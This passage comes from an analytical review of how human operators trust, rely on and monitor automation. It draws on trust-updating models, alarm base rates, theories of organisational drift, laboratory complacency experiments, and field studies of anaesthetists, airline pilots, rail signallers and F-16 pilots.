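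Recovery is slow only partly because the operator gives failures extra weight. If a failure added just 1 to b, trust would fall to 0.917 and would still need 22 successes to recover. When a machine has nearly always worked, a failure is much more informative than another success, so even someone who weighs the two equally will seem to lose trust quickly and regain it slowly.

If the machine's reliability stays constant at r, trust with these weights eventually settles near r / (r + 3(1 − r)), which is about 0.86 for a machine that works 95% of the time. If trust ought to equal reliability, this operator will always trust the machine too little. But if a failure does much more harm than a success does good, trust of 0.86 may lead her to use the machine about as much as she should. Judging whether her trust is well calibrated therefore requires considering the stakes as well as the success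 rate.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who supervised simulated drones, and its typical error was about 0.07. They also labelled some participants "oscillators" and others "disbelievers", which suggests that people differ considerably in how they update their trust. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) supports this with a study of 51 participants, in which about a third had "pessimistic" trust dynamics, 8% had "optimistic" ones, and the majority were "ambivalent". A model that gives failures heavy weight probably describes only some operators.

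Trust can rise over time even when people react more strongly to bad events than to good ones. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), a bad event affected trust 1.5 times as strongly as a good one, yet total gains in trust exceeded total losses in every scenario. The scenario with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust and the worst performance. The simulation involved no real operators, so it shows only what can follow from its assumptions, but it is a reason to be careful about treating high trust as a goal.

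Some of the formula's predictions look wrong. It uses only the number of successes and failures, so twenty successes followed by a failure leave trust at the same level as a failure followed by twenty successes. Lee and See, however, cite evidence that people who start with an unreliable machine trust it less even after it improves. They also report that the effect of a fault is largest at first and then fades exponentially. In Guo and Yang's model, old experience never loses weight, and a long record makes trust very stable. After 1,000 successes, the same failure would lower trust only from 0.999 to 0.996. A crew whose equipment has just received new software should probably give the old record less weight than the model does.

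The 66 successes also restore trust only if the operator sees them. If the failure makes her switch to manual control, she may see none. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust doesn't fully recover when a machine improves. An experimenter could test whether this or lasting suspicion keeps trust low by showing operators what the automation would have done while they worked by hand.

### When an alarm or a check deserves attention

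An operator's trust in an alarm may be low for good reason even if the alarm is technically excellent. Suppose a hazard occurs in 1 of every 10,000 periods. The alarm detects 99% of hazards and sounds falsely in 1 of every 1,000 safe periods. A million periods would on average produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No hazard | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

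About 1,099 alarms sound, and 99 of them (9%) are true. Detecting every hazard would raise that share only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 would raise it to about half.

In the column for silence, only about one period in a million contains a hazard, compared with one in 10,000 before the operator had the alarm, so she has good reason to rely on its silence.

Whether an operator should respond to an alarm depends on how much could be lost if it is real. The usual rule is to check when the probability of a fault, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the burden of checking. If 9% of alarms are real, a check is worthwhile when the loss is more than about 11 times that burden. A ten-second look at the display is then worthwhile if the hazard would cause a loss equivalent to about two minutes. Without an alarm, the loss would have to be equivalent to about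 116 days. So the fact that 91% of alarms are false doesn't by itself justify ignoring them, though an operator may have other reasons, for example that looking interrupts urgent work or that she can recognise the false ones.

By the same rule, better automation can justify less frequent routine checks, but not giving them up. Suppose a navigation fault begins in one hour out of 1,000, and leaving it undetected is as bad as the effort of 10,000 checks. The expected benefit of an hourly check is then ten times the effort it takes. If better equipment makes the fault a hundred times rarer, a check after one hour is no longer worthwhile. But a fault that persists until someone finds it becomes more likely to be present as time passes, so after about ten hours a check is worth the effort again.

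Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki object to the word "complacency" because some of what researchers have called complacency may be rational sampling. Lee and See cite Moray's term "eutactic" for monitoring that balances the demands of checking against the probability of failure. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* partly supports the objection. In its model-based analysis of earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently but became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

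Rational sampling requires an estimate of how likely a fault is, however, and operators can't learn the probability of a very rare fault from experience. If a fault occurs on average once in 333 hours, a crew has about a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000 hours, so even 1,000 hours without a fault is weak evidence that faults are much rarer than that. Incentives can also distort how often operators check, because the operator spends time and effort on each check while passengers may bear most of the loss from a missed fault.

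Bainbridge and Moray would expect different results from an experiment that raised the penalty for missing a fault. In Moray's explanation, operators check rarely because checking isn't worth the trouble, so a higher penalty should make them check more. Bainbridge thought that even highly motivated people couldn't keep watching for more than about half an hour, so a higher penalty should make little difference after that.

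### How organisations change their practice

Newcomers to a control room usually learn from colleagues how often to check the automation, before they have enough experience to estimate how likely it is to fail. The engineer Jens Rasmussen, the sociologist Diane Vaughan and the organisational researcher Scott Snook each proposed a way this practice can become less safe.

In 1997 Rasmussen described organisations as working within three boundaries, beyond which they lose too much money, overload their staff or have an accident. Managers look for savings and staff look for easier ways to do the job. Both tend to move practice away from the limits they feel every day and towards the safety boundary, which is hard to see. It is especially hard to see in a system with several layers of protection, because people can weaken one layer without any immediate effect. Safety campaigns and inspections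 push practice the other way. The merchant ship owners who paid for compass magnets but didn't arrange regular examinations fit Rasmussen's description well.

Accident reports can't properly test the theory that organisations migrate towards the boundary of safe operation, because investigators locate the boundary only after someone has crossed it. It is also too easy to explain away a safe organisation by assuming that some counter-pressure existed. A better test would be to choose a measure in advance, such as how far a company's ships stay from shallow water, and track it while budgets tighten. If the distance stayed the same for years without inspections or campaigns to protect it, that would be evidence against the theory.

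Vaughan developed her theory of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found gas damage to the seals in these joints after earlier flights. They hadn't expected it, but they analysed it under NASA's procedures and judged the risk acceptable. As the shuttles kept returning safely, they came to expect the damage. Vaughan concluded that the people involved had mostly followed the rules and that their idea of an acceptable result had changed, contrary to the common belief that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

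The trust formula helps explain how sensible people could do this. Suppose trust in the seals is 22/23, and ten flights then return safely with damaged seals. An engineer who counts each safe return as a success ends up with trust of 32/33, or 0.97, while a colleague who saw the same flights but counts each damaged seal as a failure ends up with 22/53, or 0.42.

Documents could refute Vaughan's explanation of a particular case by showing that people knew they were breaking a rule and hid it, which would be better described as misconduct. A group that saw repeated harmless anomalies without changing its limits would also be evidence against her explanation.

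Snook introduced the idea of practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of how two American fighter jets shot down two American Army helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. The operation had been running for about three years, and its units had gradually adjusted the written rules to suit their own work. For example, the helicopters were using a different radio frequency and identification code from those the fighter pilots expected. These adjustments caused little trouble while the units worked apart, but when they met, each acted as though the others still followed the original plan.

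Rasmussen's account depends on pressure from costs or workload, but Snook's requires only a local habit that works better from day to day than the written rule. If an organisation had plenty of money and staff, Rasmussen would expect its margins to stop shrinking, whereas Snook would still expect its units to drift apart. Vaughan's engineers shared a judgement that changed over time, and they could reach it without breaking a rule. A team that followed every written procedure until its accident might therefore have normalized a fault, but practical drift wouldn't explain the accident. It would also count against Snook's theory if audits found that separate units stayed close to the written rules through long quiet periods without enforcement.

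Vaughan and Snook each built their theory around one disaster, so their cases can't show how often such changes are harmless or even necessary. A local adjustment that Snook would call drift might look to Hollnagel and Dekker like the adaptation that kept the operation going for three years.

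## Laboratory experiments with automation that fails

Vaughan's and Snook's theories would be hard to test in a laboratory, because organisations take years to change their practice. Theories about one operator's trust and attention are easier to test. The experimenter decides when the automation will fail, so she knows how reliable it is and can compare its reliability with what people believe and do. Most of these experiments use a computer simulation in which the participants, usually students, do several tasks at once.

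### The pasteurisation plant

Muir, Lee and Moray used a simulated milk pasteurisation plant to study trust. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could leave each on automatic or control it by hand. They did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump didn't respond accurately.

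Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray fitted a model in which trust after a trial depended on trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. Such a model produces the gradual recovery that Lee and See describe. Only 13 trials separated the two faults, so Lee and Moray could observe the start of a recovery but not changes over weeks.

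*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments on how people's trust in automation related to their use and monitoring of it. Participants used the automation when they trusted it and preferred to run the process by hand when they didn't. They also monitored it less when they trusted it more. It isn't clear which caused which, because someone who watches a pump closely also sees more of its errors and may trust it less. Lee and Moray's later comparison of trust with self-confidence may explain why the same fault would lead one person but not another to switch to manual control.

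Muir and Moray also concluded from the plant experiments that trust depends first on faith and finally on predictability, but Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) report in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* that their earlier attempt to replicate this failed. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, also lists the attempt as a failure. In the new data, overall trust depended mostly, from beginning to end, on how dependable people thought the plant was. The failed replication concerns the order in which trust develops, so it doesn't cast much doubt on the drop in trust after a fault, which several other experiments have found.

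### Constant and varying reliability

A pump fault in the dairy plant affected the output, so participants had a good chance of noticing it. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) studied failures that people would miss unless they looked for them. In a simple flight simulation, 24 participants aged 19 to 43 used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps on and off to manage the fuel, while automation watched four gauges.

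A gauge pointer moved away from its normal position sixteen times in every ten-minute block. Usually the automation detected this, lit a red warning light and corrected the problem. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

For some participants, the automation's reliability was constant, and it caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and in the last 20 minutes the automation stopped working altogether.

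The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In every later block, people whose automation varied in reliability caught significantly more of the failures than people whose automation had constant reliability. The varying-reliability group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. Once the automation had stopped completely, the constant-reliability group improved but still didn't catch up.

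People with constant 56.25% reliability monitored about as badly as those with constant 87.5% reliability. This is surprising, because seven failures every ten minutes gave them plenty of evidence that the automation was poor. However, each subgroup had only about six people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the advantage of varying reliability from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and that repetition strengthens this view. If the device keeps changing, they can't settle on a view. The experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that frequent changes kept the gauges interesting.

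The difference between the groups is better evidence of complacency than the low detection rate alone. The experimenters had told everyone to focus on the two manual tasks, although they also asked them to supervise the automation, so the instructions could explain some of the missed failures. But the group with varying reliability had the same instructions and caught many more failures without doing measurably worse at tracking or fuel management. The other participants could therefore have monitored the automation better with little effect on their manual tasks.

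*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the team's journal article, reports two experiments with 40 participants in total. The substantial difference began at about 20 minutes. People detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, so the effect seems to occur only when other tasks compete for attention. That result doesn't refute Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching an uneventful display, because the sessions lasted only half an hour and the gauges in the main experiment malfunctioned 96 times an hour.

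### When an aid is worse than none

People who miss many of an aid's errors could do worse with a poor enough aid than with none. In 2007 Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments and estimated that this happens when the aid is right less than about 70% of the time. Yang and colleagues relied on this estimate in choosing to test only aids that were at least 70% reliable. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, put the threshold at 70–75%.

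The estimate averages over different tasks, so neither figure should be treated as a constant. The break-even point for a particular task should depend on how well people do it alone and how much effort it takes to check the aid. Overall reliability also depends on how often there is something to detect, which makes the 70% figure nearly useless for rare hazards. If a hazard occurs once in 10,000 periods, an alarm can be right in 99.9% of periods even if 91% of its alerts are false, and a broken alarm that never sounded would be right in 99.99%.

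Zhang and colleagues tested aids above and below the threshold. In their first experiment, 36 students judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, and some shapes were harder to classify than others. Each student did 400 trials without an aid, 400 with an aid that was right 82% of the time and 400 with one that was right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The three sets of trials took place in separate sessions of about an hour.

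The 50% aid made people slower than having no aid. The 82% aid didn't help much. It raised accuracy on the difficult shapes by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues also compared the full spread of response times with and without an aid to see whether the advice made decisions more efficient. Correct advice made no reliable difference, and wrong advice on easy shapes made decisions less efficient.

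People did follow the 82% aid, as they were more accurate when it was right than when it was wrong. The 50% aid had no clear effect of this kind. The experiment may understate how much people relied on the 82% aid. Zhang and colleagues excluded four participants who were right less than half the time when that aid misled them on difficult shapes, on the grounds that they weren't engaging with the task. Someone who copied the aid's answers would have had the same pattern of errors, so the exclusions may have removed the people who relied on it most.

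A second experiment with 36 other students mixed the two aids and the unaided trials at random. This time the 82% aid clearly improved accuracy on difficult shapes, but not on easy ones. Students still responded fastest without an aid. When the researchers analyzed correct and wrong advice separately, an aid's overall reliability had little further effect on accuracy. They suggest that people had trouble forming a separate expectation for each aid and paid more attention to whether each suggestion looked right.

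Doing better with an aid than without one is also quite a low standard. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Rieger and Manzey in which an aid partly made up for the effects of time pressure, but people using it still did worse than the aid would have done alone.

### False alarms, misses and all-or-nothing habits

People can develop different habits with two alarms that have the same overall reliability, because false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang cite research in which alarms prone to false alarms hurt performance more than alarms prone to misses.

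Schuler and Yang tracked how these habits develop in their own experiment. They gave 41 university students 100 ten-second trials with two tasks. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross-hair, and they searched four photographs for a human figure. Each task had its own display. The students could see only one display at a time, and switching took half a second. An automated aid announced "danger" or "safe". Of its 30 danger alerts, 21 were correct (70%), as were 59 of its 70 safe messages (84%).

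The researchers measured how often students accepted these messages without looking at the photographs. They called this blind compliance when the student reported a threat after an alert, and blind reliance when the student did nothing after a safe message. Between the first and last quarters of the experiment, blind compliance rose from 29% to 54% and blind reliance from 44% to 65%.

Checking less often seems to have been sensible here. Threat-detection scores stayed about the same, while tracking scores rose by 29%. Some of that rise may have come from practice, though students also spent more time on the tracking display. The scoring rewarded this, because a trial was worth up to ten points for tracking and only five for threat detection. Real surveillance operators would presumably not value tracking twice as much as detecting threats.

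On average, students followed the aid roughly as often as it was right, but many settled on doing nearly the same thing every time. By the last quarter, 20 of the 41 accepted more than 90% of safe messages without looking, up from 8 in the first quarter. Students split over the danger alerts, which were less accurate. About 15 accepted more than 90% of them without looking, and about as many did so for fewer than 10%. Schuler and Yang call the latter behaviour "extreme disuse", but it includes people who looked at the photographs after every alert, which is a reasonable way to use an alarm.

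Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, followed this up by testing five versions of the aid with 25 participants each. Participants adjusted to alerts and silence separately, according to how often each was correct. They gave up some accuracy in detecting threats to pay more attention to tracking. Schuler also pooled earlier studies and found that people check more when automation performs worse. People also seemed to react more strongly to failures to alert than to false alarms, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

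Telling people how reliable an aid is doesn't replace experience with it. Schuler's participants adjusted only slightly faster when they had this information. It can also mislead people. Zhang and colleagues describe a warehouse simulation in which the aid was always 75% reliable, but the experimenters told participants that it was 60%, 75% or 90%. People who heard 60% or even the correct 75% underestimated the aid, while those who heard 90% judged it more accurately. This may be because people notice errors more than they notice correct answers.

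### How one failure changes trust

Yang and colleagues measured trust after every recommendation. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. Later, they were shown pairs of pictures and tried to pick the one they had seen from each pair. On each of 40 trials, the participant chose a picture, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. Participants then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

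| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as right advice raised it, with the participant's own choices held constant. One failure of a mostly reliable aid is more informative than one success, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that people overreact to failures.

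Trust also depended on how the trial ended. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when participants followed it and made a mistake, but by only 3.7 when they stuck to their own correct answer. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the advice was equally wrong in both cases. Alternatively, participants may have been more likely to follow wrong advice when they trusted the aid more, and so had more trust to lose. If the bias is real, it fits Vaughan's account of the Challenger engineers, who stayed confident in the seals while shuttles kept returning safely. However, a picture-memory task is very different from judging the safety of a space shuttle.

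Correct advice raised trust more when the participant's first choice had been wrong. Yang and colleagues argue from this that trust in an aid depends partly on a person's own ability, so researchers shouldn't treat trust and self-confidence as independent.

The aid's overall reliability didn't significantly affect the size of these individual changes. It affected trust because less reliable aids failed more often. After 40 trials, or about nine minutes of use, average trust was 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid, so on average people trusted the more reliable aids more. These figures don't show that people trusted the 70% aid too little, because a trust rating of 57 isn't an estimate that the aid is right 57% of the time.

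### Does trust predict use?

Muir and Moray's participants used automation more when they trusted it more, but US Army aviators in a later study did not. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators handled communications, monitored a system, tracked a target and managed resources. They could turn on automation for any of these tasks when they liked, or when a prompt appeared because their performance had dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

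The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels. Their use was not significantly related to their general trust in automation or to their reported trust in this system after each trial. The type of task mattered much more. They chose to automate resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They accepted prompts more often when they reported a higher workload. When they used automation for an extra 10% of the time, their task score was about one point higher, but the work didn't feel any easier.

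This is weak evidence against a link between trust and use, because a study of 17 people could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The aviators also had only ten minutes with each level of reliability, and Ranes and colleagues set those levels by changing how quickly and accurately the automation performed, differences that may have been hard to notice. Still, the results make sense for busy people. An aviator with four tasks may turn on automation she doesn't much trust because she can't do everything herself.

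A longer experiment suggests that personal preference matters as well. Forty people trained for three hours on a simulated industrial process with six levels of automation, then worked with it in a test lasting two and a half hours. The system was 100% or 50% reliable in training and 100% or 60% reliable in the test. Most people seldom changed the level, and they usually chose one that automated most of the work but left the decisions to them.

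These people's experience in training had little effect on their performance or complacency in the test. This seems to conflict with Lee and See's evidence that early failures leave lasting distrust, although trust can stay low without affecting performance. During the test, people became complacent with the reliable system, and the unreliable one lowered their performance and self-confidence. The drop in self-confidence complicates Lee and Moray's rule, because if a failing machine makes an operator doubt herself as well as the machine, she may not go back to manual control.

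Estimating an aid's reliability more accurately may not make someone better at monitoring it. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Merritt and others in which people changed their estimates as an aid's reliability changed. Merritt and others found no evidence that these adjustments predicted who would perform better or catch more failures.

### Short sessions and frequent failures

Participants in most of these experiments met more automation errors in an hour or two than many operators would meet in years.

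| Experiment | Time with the automation | Errors each person met |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray (1992) | 60 trials over three days | 2 pump faults |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | 100 minutes before the complete failure | 20 to 70 missed malfunctions |
| Yang and colleagues | 40 trials, about 9 minutes in the laboratory | About 4 to 12 wrong recommendations |
| Schuler and Yang | 100 trials, about 17 minutes | 9 false alarms and 11 misses |
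| Zhang and colleagues, first experiment | 800 aided trials, about 2 hours | About 270 wrong suggestions |

A ship's crew whose navigation system developed a fault once every 333 hours would need more than 6,000 hours to see 20 faults. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants saw at least that many in 100 minutes. Frequent failures probably remind people to keep checking, so operators of very reliable equipment may check less than the participants did. But the participants also had little to lose. Yang and colleagues, for example, paid a performance bonus of one to five dollars. Someone who could lose a ship might check more often, and we can't tell from the experiments which influence is stronger.

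Participants in the picture-memory, surveillance and shape experiments also received feedback after every trial. A navigator may not find out for hours that a position was wrong, and may never find out if the error does no harm. People's ability to adjust to an aid within minutes in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence of how quickly they would do so at work.

Short sessions can't show the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. In one experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had participants do three tasks by hand for ten minutes, automated one of the tasks for the next ten, and then returned it to manual control. They repeated this four times and found no lasting drop in performance, but people are unlikely to lose a skill in ten minutes.

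Using students as participants is less of a limitation for studying basic attention than for studying professional habits. A working pilot has practised scanning instruments for years and may have learned when to distrust a particular display from a colleague who had seen it fail. The participants in these experiments mostly worked alone with a machine they had never used before, and nobody taught them the kind of old workaround that operators keep using after its purpose has been forgotten.

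## Fieldwork with crews and clinicians using new automation

Unlike most laboratory participants, people at work can rearrange the equipment, ask a colleague how she copes with it, or put off using it until a quieter moment. Researchers learn about these adjustments by watching or interviewing workers, including some that the workers would probably not think to mention.

### A new monitor in heart surgery

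Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, observed anaesthetists who were starting to use a new computerised patient monitor. They followed 22 heart or chest operations, most with a heart-lung machine, and traced how the physicians worked with the computer in each.

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) compares the new monitor with the separate devices the anaesthetist had used before, each of which displayed the data from a single sensor. The new monitor put all the data on one screen, in windows that she could open and arrange through menus. She had more choice about what to display, but she couldn't see everything at once. Windows also piled up and could cover readings she needed, so she had to tidy the screen from time to time.

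This extra work came mostly at the busiest moments. While a patient is stable, the anaesthetist needs few readings and has time for menus. When the patient gets worse, she has to check and compare more readings while also talking to the surgeon and giving treatment. If the blood pressure suddenly falls and she wants to check three related measurements, she may have to remember which menu leads to each one while she prepares a drug, whereas with separate devices she would look in three familiar places. Cook and Woods call equipment with this pattern clumsy automation, a term the psychologist Earl Wiener had used for cockpit computers that save work when there is little to do and add to it when there is a lot.

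The anaesthetists adapted in two ways. One was system tailoring, which means changing a device's set-up so that people can keep working as before. They kept the windows in a fixed layout, which made the computer behave more like the old row of separate displays. The other was task tailoring, which means people changing their own work to suit the device. They did what menu work they could during quiet periods, so that they would need the menus less when the operation became demanding. They also stuck to a few standard routes through the menus to avoid getting lost.

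Both adaptations were sensible, but they left much of the new system unused. In the first three months, the physicians used only some of the menu options. A fixed layout also suits operations that go as expected. If an unusual complication calls for a reading that isn't on the screen, the anaesthetist has to search for it through menus she has rarely used while also managing the complication. Woods and colleagues call such adaptations brittle because they work well only in a narrow range of conditions.

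Tailoring also hides problems from the people who could fix them. A designer who visited the hospital after a few months might see no problems with the monitor, because the anaesthetists had already worked out how to avoid them.

### Drug pumps and repairs without a diagnosis

Woods and colleagues also describe investigations of a device that controlled the flow of heart and blood-pressure drugs during surgery. The investigations began after several incidents in which the device delivered a drug when it was supposed to be off or halted.

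The physician set a target in drops per minute, and the infusion device counted the drops and adjusted the flow. She might have six of these devices set up for one operation. Each one's small display gave little indication of whether any drug was flowing, and the same fault could produce several different alarm messages. The alarms were most frequent when the patient was coming off the heart-lung machine, when physicians most needed precise control of the drugs.

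The physicians knew the device was easy to set up wrongly and took precautions, but these were mostly ineffective. In the incidents, they saw the patient's condition change but didn't realise that the device was causing it. They treated the change correctly with other therapies, and no patient came to harm.

The physicians' skill therefore protected the patients but also hid the flaw. A physician who brings a patient's blood pressure back to normal has little reason to suspect a pump that she believes is off. If she had been less skilled, the patient might have been harmed and the hospital might have discovered the problem sooner. This is a serious problem for any organisation that examines its equipment only after someone is harmed.

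### What airline pilots got used to

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. A glass cockpit replaces many of the older dials with computer screens, and the 757's computers could also manage much of the flight. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight.

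The pilots were mostly adapting to automation that did what its designers intended, so these reservations weren't mainly about breakdowns. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener wrote that the equipment was highly reliable and worked "as advertised". It reduced physical work but required more planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives, and it created opportunities for new and more serious errors.

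Some of the difficulty faded with experience. Roscoe (1992), a medical consultant to Britannia Airways, interviewed 37 pilots who had flown the similar Boeing 767 for at least a year, and 32 recalled that their workload had often been higher while they were converting to it. Such memories are imprecise, but a new cockpit very likely does become easier to use. Hutchins (1999) repeated part of Wiener's survey and also found that pilots became more comfortable with the automation with experience.

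Other difficulties lasted longer. Hutchins's pilots gave much the same answers as Wiener's had a decade earlier, so whatever individual pilots learned had not removed the problems for later pilots. In the late 1990s, Australian air safety investigators surveyed pilots in the Asia-Pacific region, who were very positive about automation but said it could still surprise them.

Automation can keep surprising pilots because their experience with it tends to be narrow. According to Woods and colleagues, pilots become proficient in some of the automation's modes and use those for most flights. They may have learned about the other modes in training but be unable to apply that knowledge in the air. They also miss mode changes that the automation makes by itself, especially during a busy descent.

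When air traffic controllers change their instructions frequently, pilots often abandon the flight management computer's complex modes and control the plane more directly, which they call "escaping." This is a good workaround because typing takes time that a busy pilot doesn't have. But a pilot who always escapes at busy moments gets no practice using the complex modes under pressure. She may feel more comfortable each year because she has found a routine that avoids the parts she doesn't understand, so growing comfort isn't good evidence of better calibration.

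### Mistrust as a habit

In *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline, about three-quarters of whom had flown their current type of aircraft for more than two years. Many had developed their own ways of managing the automation, independently of their training. Some read every mode change aloud so that the other pilot would check it too. Some avoided the mode that manages a descent automatically and selected a rate of descent themselves. One checked waypoint times and fuel use by traditional methods and used this as a reminder to check the computer's other results.

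Several pilots deliberately thought of the automation as worse than it was. One compared it to a bad copilot during mode changes, and another assumed it would fail to level off at the selected altitude. This may be poor calibration, but it is quite a good rule for deciding when to look at the altimeter, because the check takes a few seconds and missing an altitude can bring the aircraft into conflict with another.

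It is hard to know how consistently the pilots followed these habits. In the survey, 85% said they flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed. Yet one respondent, whose job included checking other pilots, wrote that most of those he flew with didn't compare the automation with the basic instruments, and another complained that too many copilots relied on the automation. The pilots who answered may have been unusually conscientious. They may also have described their habits more generously than a colleague would have, which is a good reason to observe pilots directly.

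### Rail signallers and the importance of understanding

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched signallers in four British control centres supervise Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which should go first when some are late. ARS doesn't show in advance which route it will set, so signallers have to predict this from experience.

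Rail signallers can turn off Automatic Route Setting (ARS), but they rarely do. They usually leave it on and intervene only where they don't trust it, either by disabling it over one section of track or by setting a route themselves before ARS can set a different one. Most experiments can't reveal this selective intervention because they offer only a choice between automatic and manual control.

The study included 21 signallers, each with at least five years' experience of ARS. A researcher sat with them for a total of 24 sessions of 90 minutes each, and every five seconds recorded what they were doing.

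| Activity | Average share of time | Range between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 48% | 16–73% |
| Not doing signalling work | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4–21% |

The workstations differed, but signallers at the same workstation also differed a great deal, even though the researcher visited at the same time of day and traffic was nearly identical. One signaller chose not to use ARS at all.

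The signallers also changed how closely they watched the screens. They sat up when they expected to intervene and leaned back when they didn't. Sometimes a signaller intervened after a period of leaning back, so he must still have been following the trains. No signaller left the desk for three minutes or more. Watching more closely when trouble seems likely resembles the rational sampling Moray described. However, the researchers didn't measure whether the signallers missed anything, so we can't tell whether they watched closely enough.

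After the session, each signaller rated 19 statements about ARS. Balfe and colleagues compared the eight who had intervened least with the five who had intervened most, judging each person against others at the same workstation. Those who intervened less were more likely to say that they trusted ARS, could rely on it, and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The groups didn't differ significantly on any statement about ARS's competence. Balfe and colleagues concluded that, contrary to most laboratory research, understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence for trust in real safety-critical systems.

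I think the evidence supports a narrower conclusion.

 

Balfe and colleagues compared signallers using the same automation, ARS, at the same desk, unlike experimenters who vary an aid's reliability. The actual reliability of ARS was the same for all of them, so it couldn't explain why some intervened more than others. The signallers also agreed that ARS worked well on normal days, and most thought it worked badly during disruption, so their opinions of its competence could explain little either. Reliability explains why people trust one system more than another, but users of the same system may well differ because of how well they understand it.

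The statistics are also fragile. There were 57 comparisons, covering 19 statements for each of three activities (monitoring, intervening and time away from signalling work). If there were no real differences, about three would still pass the usual test of significance by chance; nine actually passed. The comparison on intervention included only 13 people, so a real difference in opinions about competence could easily have gone undetected.

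It is also unclear whether understanding ARS leads signallers to intervene less, or whether intervening less lets them see more of its decisions and so understand it better. General goodwill toward ARS may have affected the answers too. Signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information about what it is going to do, although everyone had the same system and it gives no advance notice of its routes.

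### Fighter pilots and a system that seldom acts

A signaller sees ARS set routes all day, whereas a fighter pilot may never see the automatic ground collision avoidance system prevent a crash. The US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with this system in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot hasn't acted by the last moment when recovery is possible, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

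Pilots had good reasons to doubt the system, because it takes over the controls close to the ground without the pilot's consent, and an unnecessary pull-up could be dangerous in combat or near another aircraft. Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed test pilots and, later, pilots in operational squadrons. In Balfe and colleagues' summary of the research on test pilots, trust depended on the system's false-alarm rate, performance and transparency, and on the pilots' familiarity with the manoeuvre it flew.

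In the first year of interviews with operational pilots, Ho, Lyons and colleagues found that most accepted the system while staying somewhat sceptical. Accounts of pilots it had saved increased their trust. The pilots interviewed tended to blame its faults on particular hardware, which may be why nuisance activations didn't turn them against the concept.

In the picture-memory experiment, errors affected trust more than successes did. For the fighter pilots, successes may matter more, because one documented save can outweigh several nuisance activations. The flight data show where the aircraft was heading, and the pilot survives to describe what happened. Most pilots also learned about the saves from others, which fits Lee and See's point that reputation affects trust. But a save shows only that the system can work. To know how often it would fail, a pilot would also need a record of the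 crashes it should have prevented but didn't.

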